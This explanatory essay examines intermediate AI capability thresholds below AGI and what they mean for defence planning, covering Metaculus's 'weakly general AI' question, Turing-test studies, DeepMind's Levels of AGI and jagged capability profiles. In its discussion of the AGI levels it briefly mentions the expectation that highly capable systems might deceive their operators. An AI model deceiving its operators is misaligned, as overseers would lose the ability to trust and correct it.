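# Intermediate AI capability thresholds below general intelligence and their military relevance

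## What a capability threshold below general intelligence is

A capability threshold is a stated level of performance that an AI system reaches by passing a specified test. Intermediate thresholds lie between narrow AI, which does a single kind of task, such as playing chess or steering a car, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across roughly the whole range of mental tasks, though definitions differ. Well before anyone agrees that AGI exists, a system that can do a large share of human mental work, but not all of it, might change how armed forces gather intelligence, plan and fight.

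The term "AGI" had a military connection from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by the physicist Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that could take over in essentially any phase of an operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on because some researchers felt that projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had pulled the field away from broadly capable machines. IBM credits Goertzel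 with coining the term "narrow AI" for systems like Deep Blue.

There is no settled definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight, ranging from doing most economically valuable work at human level to causing change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts depend heavily on which definition is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against six families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task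 performance. It did not hold under three others, the economic family required evidence that nobody had supplied, and the last family rejects yes-or-no verdicts. One person did all the scoring, so the details are open to argument, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

The space below AGI is even less well defined, because it has no agreed name. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" in a 2023 book for AI that can achieve complex goals with little oversight; P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence* reproduces the passage. A post on the forum LessWrong, *artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto agi*, offers "artificial expert intelligence", a term its author dates to about 2018. None of these names has an accepted test. The closest to working definitions are a question on the forecasting site Metaculus,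 a ladder of levels from Google DeepMind, and a percentage score based on tests of human cognition.

### Three kinds of likeness

All of these use human thought as the yardstick, but "like human thought" can mean at least three things.

A capability threshold can mean the point at which judges cannot tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and must decide which is the person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that this made little news. The result depends on the judges as well as the machine. A machine can also fail by being too good, because a correspondent who does long division instantly is obviously not a person.

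Mimicry can also mean coverage, where a system can do the same range of things as people, even if everyone knows it is a machine. From here on, "mimicry" means performing as people do across a broad range of mental abilities, by whatever process. Burnell and colleagues explicitly adopt this sense in their framework, which concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

Or it can mean that the inner process resembles ours. This is by far the hardest to test, but it affects what we can infer from test results. When a person does well in an exam, we expect them to cope with similar problems because we know roughly how human minds work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this inference goes badly wrong with AI models, which lack some of the processes behind human performance. In one of its examples, a coding agent working on a chess endgame problem kept going despite repeated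 failures, though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked its positions. Carchidi (2022), writing for the defence site War on the Rocks, had earlier warned military educators against reading human abilities into machines.

The Metaculus question combines a Turing-style conversation test with a few exam and game tasks, so it tests indistinguishability from humans and, to a limited extent, coverage of tasks. DeepMind's levels and the cognitive score are both based on coverage. None of the three requires a human-like process, so a system can meet any of them and still fail in ways no human would. A planner therefore can't assume that a system that meets one of these thresholds will handle tasks in the field that the test didn't include.

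### The parts of a threshold

Whether a model meets a capability threshold depends on each of the threshold's five parts. The first is the ability tested. The second is the human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. The third is the cut-off, the score that counts as enough. The fourth is the aggregation rule, which combines many scores into one result, for example by averaging them or by requiring a pass on every test. The fifth is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do.

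Suppose testers score an invented AI system, Kestrel, on five abilities. Each score is the percentage of a sample of adults with a secondary education that Kestrel outperforms. It gets 95 for language, 98 for world knowledge, 80 for reasoning, 15 for long-term memory and 42 for planning. These scores make up its cognitive profile. The threshold is an average of at least 50, and Kestrel passes with 66. The examples that follow change one part of this case at a time and keep the others fixed.

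| Part changed | Original | New version | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Average 66 | Pass |
| Abilities tested | All five | Reasoning, memory and planning only | Average 45.7 | Fail |
| Human baseline | Adults with secondary education | Experienced staff officers | Average 47 | Fail |
| Cut-off | 50 | 75 | Average 66 | Fail |
| Aggregation rule | Average of at least 50 | At least 50 on every ability | Lowest score 15 | Fail |
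| Elicitation | Web search, a notes file, several attempts | No tools, one attempt | Average 47.6 | Fail |

(The assumed scores are 75, 85, 55, 5 and 15 in the staff-officer row, and 88, 80, 45, 5 and 20 in the row without tools.) The model is the same in every row. The claim that Kestrel has "reached human level" is true by the standard in the top row, but five people using other standards could truthfully deny it.

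Real tests have the same problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are old now and the ratios will have changed, but changing only the time limit changed which group scored higher.

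The human baseline is often the weakest part. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI. That baseline is sensible for testing whether an AI can do what people generally do, but poor for testing whether it can do an intelligence analyst's work. Many published comparisons do not address this choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, says developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that human baselines often lack the rigour needed for a reliable comparison.

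Elicitation causes a different problem. Evaluators can always try better prompts or more attempts, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model could do. Tools can also change what a test measures. As Burnell and colleagues point out, a memory test becomes a search test once the system can look things up, yet testing the model alone would misrepresent a product that people use with tools. Outsiders often cannot tell which setup was used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that the documentation of elicitation was among the weaker areas across the industry.

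### Jaggedness

Kestrel's profile is jagged, with scores ranging from 15 to 98. A jagged profile combines very high scores on some abilities with very low scores on others, and current systems usually have one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found much the same shape in all of them. Memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. The gap is even wider when physical tasks are included. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, even as scores on software tasks rise rapidly.

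Capability is also uneven at a much finer scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "holes" of high error within otherwise competent areas, where a small change of wording or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Users cannot locate these holes from a good average score.

Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives several reasons to think that the unevenness of AI's abilities might last. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and much worse for business strategy. Some jobs come with all their context in text, while others depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which colleague to call. Some require physical work. Military systems, unlike a scientist's AI assistant, also face adversaries who want them to fail, and models remain fairly easy to trick. This suggests that test scores earned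 without an adversary will overstate performance in war. Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive deserves as much attention as the end point. She does not claim that AI will stay weak at any of these things, and she thinks jagged progress could still be very disruptive.

The order matters because a dangerous task does not need every human ability. Suppose that AGI requires everything on some long list of abilities, and that breaking into computer networks requires four of them. AGI then arrives with the slowest ability on the whole list, and the hacking system arrives with the slowest of its four. On those assumptions it cannot come later than AGI, and the more spread out the arrival dates are, the earlier it will tend to come. (With an averaging rule this guarantee disappears. High scores elsewhere could carry a system over the line for AGI while it still could not hack anything.)

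Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined, and name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as areas where this could happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing AGI as a policy trigger with three specific abilities: highly sophisticated cyber attack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It observes that a system might threaten national security but not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. I think this is a serious challenge to any threshold based on similarity to humans.

 

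A list of dangerous abilities, though, covers only the dangers its writers thought to include. A broad threshold might cover a system whose military use comes from combining many ordinary skills.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even a well-built threshold marks only one kind of event. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often treat as one. Capability existence begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when people build the ability into widely used products or work practices. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become widespread. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different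 stages.

The time between stages varies widely. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The report synthesizes published work and was drafted largely by language models under human direction, so the three stages are a way to sort claims rather than a measured pattern.

For security policy, Sarma and colleagues emphasise capability, because a model that can help to design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They add that whether a new ability favours the attacker also depends on practical barriers to using it. Both points apply to armed forces, since a rival's laboratory may hold a dangerous ability that outsiders have not seen, and a rival's army may take years to get any use from even a well-known ability.

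### What planners need from a threshold

Defence planners decide what forces, equipment and training a country will need for conflicts that may never happen. According to Sarma and colleagues, they pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and prepare responses to them. They do this without waiting for agreement on how likely a conflict is.

Lead time is the time a defence organisation needs to turn a decision into fielded equipment, trained people or doctrine (the agreed principles by which a force fights). Better AI shortens some of it, but the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that prototypes still have to go through physical trials, and that testing capacity limits how fast new capability can appear. Actual lead times have to be measured, but suppose a counter to some AI ability takes six years to field and the ability will matter in 2032. The decision to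 build the counter then has to be made in 2026, so a threshold that systems cross in 2031 would come five years too late to prompt it, even if the threshold is accurate. In RAND's 2024 wargames about AGI, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

The military system the planner has in mind also matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that "military AI" lumps together systems with almost nothing in common, and sorts them loosely into four groups.

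Decision support systems help people to understand a situation or choose a course of action. Palantir's MetaConstellation merges data from satellites, radar and social media, and Israel's Lavender scores individuals as possible targets from their phone records, social connections and changes of address. The main worry about these systems is that people will leave grave judgements to them or accept their recommendations too readily. With autonomous weapons, the concern is more simply whether they work reliably. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can pick out fixed targets without an operator, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these frames would make less than ten hours of film, and doubt that this is enough training data. The comparison is loose, since well-chosen stills can be far more varied than continuous footage. More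 ambitiously, the German firm Helsing has let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in a practice air battle, with a human supervisor on board.

Process optimisation covers maintenance, refuelling and the search for new tactics. The US Air Force's PANDA system, for example, predicts which aircraft parts will need repair. Such systems may learn little from the worst failures because the data is lost when the aircraft crashes. The last group of applications is bureaucratic work. The Pentagon uses GAMECHANGER to search its large collection of policy documents, and Ask Sage gives officials access to language models for coding, purchasing and analysis. Even routine uses can cause harm if a model replaces a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning.

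Most of these systems are narrow, and several were in military use before any AI came near an intermediate threshold. A cognitive test shows almost nothing about whether a missile's image recognition works in fog. It could show more about tools like Ask Sage, which run on general-purpose language models and combine reading, memory, reasoning and planning. The abilities of these tools can change whenever a developer releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time), and military procurement programmes do not control when that happens.

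## Metaculus's forecasting question on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events into a single forecast for each. Its closest thing to a public test for an intermediate threshold is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020. According to the 2023 version of its background notes (Metaculus, 2023), the question was asked because expert surveys disagreed widely. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth thought even odds would not come until 2100 or later.

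To count as weakly general, a single unified software system has to manage four things, each easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass as human, and do so reliably, in a Turing test as tough as the one set for the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, from images of the pages alone;
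- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

### The abilities behind the four feats

The question does not attach a mental ability to each feat, but the history of the tests makes the intention fairly clear.

The Loebner Prize was a long-running contest for chatbots. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that its silver prize required a program to convince judges that the human was the AI. This criterion is a proxy for open-ended conversation, including the social sense needed to keep up a pretence. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the question's four criteria because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail.

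Winograd problems test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The drum would not fit in the van because it was too big," "it" means the drum, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it mean the van. A reader can work this out only by knowing something about drums and vans. Early sets were small and partly solvable by word association, so the Metaculus question requires a robust version such as WinoGrande, a much larger set filtered to remove easy clues.

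The SAT criterion tests both reading a printed page and school mathematics. The pass mark was 600 out of 800 in 2016. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, so that a pass reflects reasoning rather than memory.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge tests exploration and planning. The player has to climb down ladders, jump a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, and random button-pressing almost never gets that far. DeepMind's 2015 program, which learned dozens of Atari games, scored zero on it. Later specialist programs mastered the game, but with billions of frames of practice. The question's limit of 100 hours of play is about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, so it tests how quickly a program learns.

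In 2020, specialist programs existed for each of these four feats, but the question was about combining them in one system. The blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) conceded that the feats were easier than full human-level intelligence, but argued that a system would need impressive general intelligence to succeed in so many different domains.

### The 2025 Turing test

The best-known evidence on the conversation criterion comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which 126 students and 158 paid online workers played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then judged which was the person.

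The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang. Interrogators then picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games. They picked LLaMa in 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, the figures were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa.

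Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules. Interrogators chose it as the human 23% of the time, which suggests that they could usually spot a crude machine. But GPT-4o, playing without a persona, got only 21% despite being far more capable than ELIZA, so the test doesn't measure general ability. Jones and Bergen say it measures humanlikeness, which is whether a machine can stand in for a person in a short chat without the other side noticing. That matters a good deal for fraud and impersonation, and UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* raises the same worry about online trust.

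It is less clear that five minutes with a student counts as a Loebner Silver-type test. In interpreting the criterion, Metaculus administrators have cited transcripts of past contests in which judges gave the chatbots Winograd problems, which suggests that the judges should be more probing. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. They call it premature to claim that a machine has passed the test. However, they tested the older GPT-4, so their result provides little evidence about GPT-4.5 or later models.

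In a Finnish experiment with no time limit, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish against GPT-5.2, which had written its own persona prompt. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected judges to beat the machine, but 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the result is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is every verdict right, so the judges may have done modestly better than chance. In 23 exchanges judges cited colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author, and they were right in two.

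Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Passing as a student might therefore not mean that a system could also pass as a sergeant.

### Why the question is still open

Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median date of 3 September 2027. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

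In July 2023 the forecast was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The predicted date then began to move later.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | about 15 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
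| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 | Lifeboat Foundation |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.7 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 | Metaculus |

In the 35 months between July 2023 and June 2026, the median forecast date became 29 months later, even though AI systems improved greatly over that period.

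Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave the likely explanation in a post on X on 14 February 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT score, leaving only the Atari game.

Parts of this tally don't hold up. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd set but only about 78% on WinoGrande, so it did not meet the "robust" criterion. Later models do far better, and it would be surprising if a 2026 frontier model failed. GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but the criterion also limits the training data and requires the system to work from page images. Whether GPT-4.5 passed depends on how tough the Loebner judges have to be. The tally also combines results from three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything.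 AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) likewise argues, in discussing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that abilities a company has shown across several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. Mollick was probably right that Atari was the only serious obstacle left, but no single system had three certified passes.

This obstacle matters so much because the question requires a pass on all four tests. The chance of passing all four cannot be higher than the chance of passing the least likely one. If forecasters give Montezuma's Revenge a 40% chance by a certain date and each of the other three tests 99%, their forecast for the whole question can't exceed 40%, and further progress in conversation or mathematics will not raise that limit.

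The question can stay open because nobody has run the required tests, even if an AI system could pass them. It requires a system that somebody has devised, tested and publicly announced, and a company gains little from testing its system on a 1984 video game under rules written in 2020. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and says the Atari criterion is keeping it open.

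Meanwhile, models have become very good at games that should be harder. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra also finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours, for $571 in usage charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

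*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that four AI agents, placed in a new Minecraft world and instructed only to defeat the Ender Dragon, did so in a little over 27 hours, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. The task involves a far longer chain of dependent steps than Montezuma's Revenge. The result still would not satisfy a criterion like the Atari one, because the agents controlled their players through a software library, and the question requires visual input and standard controls.

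### Objections to the list, and the case for keeping it

The Minecraft run also shows how hard it can be to judge whether a system is "unified". The requirement was meant to exclude a combination of four specialist programs. The check, which Matuschak quotes, is that the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning or report its progress in words. But a language model could arguably satisfy that wording by handing the Atari game to a separately trained player, reading that player's log and giving a fluent commentary. A model that writes its own game-playing program is even harder to classify, since people also write programs and this isn't counted against their intelligence.

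Outsiders have almost no way to check the limit of ten SAT exams in a model's training data, because developers train on huge collections of text that they rarely publish, and exams from 2015 to 2020 have had years to spread across the web with their answers. The limit may disqualify every large language model if read strictly, and it has no effect if read loosely. Either way, it has little to do with how good the models are at mathematics. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

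The Atari criterion limits hours of play, but it doesn't clearly exclude a model trained on walkthroughs of the game.

A deeper complaint is that the four feats may not measure what people mean by general ability. In an argument reproduced in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Valerio Capraro objects that benchmark scores are different from the ability to handle novelty, and that quite different processes can produce the same output. If that is right, a system could pass all four tests and still be brittle. The list can also be too demanding. Matuschak's notes include the view that GPT-4 was already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did most short intellectual tasks at least as well as an educated teenager. By that standard, the question should have resolved years ago.

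The forecast is hard to interpret because some forecasters presumably read the detailed resolution criteria while others answer only the headline question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that forecasting sites are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

Looser criteria would be worse, though, because a forecast can be scored only if somebody can establish what happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) treats accurate resolution as a basic requirement for evaluating forecasters. A rival Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, left the outcome to agreement among industry experts, and one would-be trader refused to take part because they considered such experts biased. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of NVIDIA announced that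 "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said much the same of Astra. AGI Society points out that neither of them named a definition or a test, so nobody can score either claim.

The Metaculus question is at least specific enough to show that the median forecast date, July 2023, passed without a resolution. This doesn't make the forecasters bad, since half of their probability lay after the median and one question is too little to judge anyone's calibration. Rewriting the Atari clause now would make the question more sensible but the earlier forecasts worthless. Keeping the list fixed is therefore defensible for scoring forecasters, but precision about an outdated test is little help in warning a government.

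### The stronger question

Metaculus also has a question on the first "general AI system", with much harder tests than the "weakly general" version. Manifold's mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, describes the conversation test as a two-hour adversarial one in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated scale model of a car from instructions, so it cannot pass without a capable robotic body, whatever its reasoning ability. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or the judgement of a committee, which makes it less likely to stay open just because nobody ran a test.

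In October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the original question's page, showed medians of 17 October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one. By the second half of 2026, the weak median had moved six weeks earlier, to September 2027, while the strong one had moved more than two and a half years earlier, to 8 November 2030. Forecasters had evidently become much more optimistic about AI, but this barely changed the weak question's median. A thinly traded Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the strong question is also too weak.

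### What a resolution would tell a defence planner

If the weak question resolved next month, a defence planner would learn that one publicly known system can learn an old platform game quickly from the screen, and can also do three things that various models could more or less do by 2025. This would be evidence that a single system can combine these abilities. The planner would still not know what unreleased systems can do, or whether this one can cope with an enemy who feeds it false data.

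The four feats are more useful to planners when considered separately. Machines that pass as people in text are directly relevant to impersonation, recruitment of agents and influence campaigns, and Jones and Bergen had good evidence in March 2025 that machines could do this. A planner who waited for all four passes would have ignored that evidence for well over a year because the Montezuma's Revenge test had not been met. The Finnish result suggests one response, which is to stop teaching staff that slang and missing commas are signs of a human. Quick learning in unfamiliar settings matters because wars keep producing situations that nobody trained for, but ARC-AGI-3 measures it more directly than Montezuma's Revenge.

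The resolution date is of little use to anyone with a long lead time, but changes in the forecast might have been more useful. In February 2021, the median forecast date was about 15 years away, more than twice the six years that the earlier example allowed for fielding a counter. By July 2023, it was two and a half years away, so a six-year programme started then would have finished too late by the forecasters' estimate. That estimate turned out to be too early, but the planner could not have known this in 2023.

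## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its list of cognitive abilities

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AI capability, whereas the Metaculus question can only resolve as a yes. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), first released in November 2023, rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A separate scale covers how much freedom people give the system.

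"Levels of AGI" did not supply a test for its levels. In March 2026, three of the researchers who wrote it (Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) joined Burnell and other colleagues in publishing a framework that lists ten cognitive abilities and describes how to measure an AI system against people on each. If the levels and the framework can be combined, they would come closer than anything on Metaculus to a graded measure of AI capability below AGI.

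### Six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should cover what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
- It should require both breadth and quality. A chatbot that attempts any sum but often gets it wrong has only the breadth.
- It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it.
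- A demonstration should be enough, since law, ethics or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use.
- Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically.
- The definition should mark stages along the path to AGI as well as the end point.

"Levels of AGI" counts abilities that a system has demonstrated, even if nobody has deployed them. This is useful to defence planners, who have to watch a rival's laboratories as well as its army. The exclusion of physical tasks makes the framework less useful to them, because a system could reach the highest level without being able to do physical work such as loading a truck.

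### The levels, and where 2023's models stood

The scale has five performance levels above "no AI". All but the lowest of the five have a cut-off set as a percentile of skilled adults. Each level can apply to narrow or general systems.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
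| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

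Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its contemporaries as of September 2023. They judged the models "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. These ratings are now out of date, since mathematics is no longer generally considered a weakness of frontier models.

The ratings were also rough estimates. DALL-E 2 counted as expert because it drew better than most people, though it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers. Morris and colleagues said that it might be only competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts good enough to get its best results.

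Google DeepMind's paper describes Competent AGI as the level closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. If so, the scale has three levels above the usual idea of AGI and only one, Emerging, for general systems below it. That level includes ChatGPT as of 2023, and would also include a vastly better model that still fell below the median on too many tasks. This seriously limits the scale's use for finding an intermediate threshold, since almost everything of interest falls within one level.

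The risks attached to the levels have a similar gap. Morris and colleagues expect the risks below Expert to come mostly from what people do with AI, job losses to grow at Expert, and extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators, to emerge at the top two levels. Their example of a military advantage is the one gained by the first country to build superintelligence. Yet they warn that the order in which AI gains skills may matter a great deal, and that strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A system could acquire that combination at any level. They suggest tying the levels to the danger thresholds that developers set for particular risks. This would help, but the thresholds, rather than the levels, would then identify most of the danger.

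### "Most tasks" and "skilled adults"

To qualify for a level as a general system, an AI must reach that level's percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and they decline to adopt even a 90% rule. In the same discussion they allow a much lower standard, saying that passing the majority of a good benchmark would be enough for practical purposes.

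This example uses an invented system, Osprey, and assumes that ten equally weighted abilities cover all cognitive tasks. Osprey is at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on eight of them and at the 20th on the other two. The top row of this table shows its level under two readings of "most". The other rows use assumed scores to show what happens when the comparison group changes.

| Comparison group | Percentile on the eight / the two | "Most" means more than half | "Most" means at least 90% |
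|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have the skill | 95 / 20 | Expert | Emerging |
| People who use the skill for a living | 60 / 5 | Competent | Emerging |
| All adults | 99 / 55 | Exceptional | Competent |

If "most" means more than half, Osprey is an Expert AGI, a level beyond what most people mean by AGI, because eight of its ten abilities are above the 90th percentile. If "most" means at least 90%, Osprey needs nine abilities at the 50th percentile to be Competent. It has eight, so it is Emerging, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023. Osprey skips Competent and drops two levels when the required share rises from 80% to 81%, because the same eight abilities meet both the 50th and 90th percentile thresholds.

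The comparison group matters just as much. Morris and colleagues define skilled adults as those who possess the relevant skill, so that a test of English writing, for example, compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. That works well for writing. It works less well for judging whether an intelligence report is reliable, which almost any educated adult can attempt and a few thousand people do professionally. The definition allows either group, and the second row shows Osprey losing a level when the professionals are the standard. (The definition rules out the last row's "all adults", but the 2026 framework uses something close to it.)

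Osprey is the same system in all six cases, yet between them they give it four of the five levels.

None of this takes account of which two of Osprey's abilities are weak. The general column requires metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills, so Osprey might not count as general if learning is one of the two. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. A headquarters would want some to be, because a system that is poor at planning and spotting deception is much less useful to it than one that is poor at poetry and music.

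### Generality by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* against sorting systems into "narrow" and "general", because generality comes in degrees and forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. This is a fair criticism of the table of AGI levels, which has only those two columns. It is a less fair criticism of the underlying definition, since Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks a system can perform.

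Their alternative has a zero for systems that can do nothing and five steps above it. They place AlphaGo at G.1, which is for systems that have mastered one task. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, like those involved in driving a Waymo robotaxi. At G.3, a system works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. G.4 requires most human cognitive domains, and G.5 requires all of them.

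The extra steps help most with narrow systems. They separate a Go program from a robotaxi, which Morris and colleagues would put in the same column. They help less with more general systems. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, even though Claude could use software tools and carry out longer sequences of actions. "Majority" in G.4 also raises the same difficulty as "most", and the scale does not specify how well a system must do a task to have mastered it.

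A fuller version of the same idea would replace the single level with the share of abilities that meet each standard. Osprey reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on none of its abilities, the 90th on 80%, the 50th on the same 80%, and the 20th on all of them. Reporting these four figures removes the need to define "most". They also show that a fifth of Osprey's abilities are well below those of an ordinary skilled person, which the label "Expert" hides.

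### The scale of autonomy

Autonomy means how far a system acts without human direction. Morris and colleagues rate it on a separate scale because a capable system does not have to act independently. At the lowest level, people do everything themselves. At the next, AI is a tool for small tasks, such as checking grammar, and then a consultant that takes on substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At higher levels it is an equal collaborator, then an expert that leads the work while people give guidance, and finally an agent that acts alone.

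Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but designers can always choose a lower one. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need to practise without automation, and a driver may need to take over if bad weather blocks the sensors.

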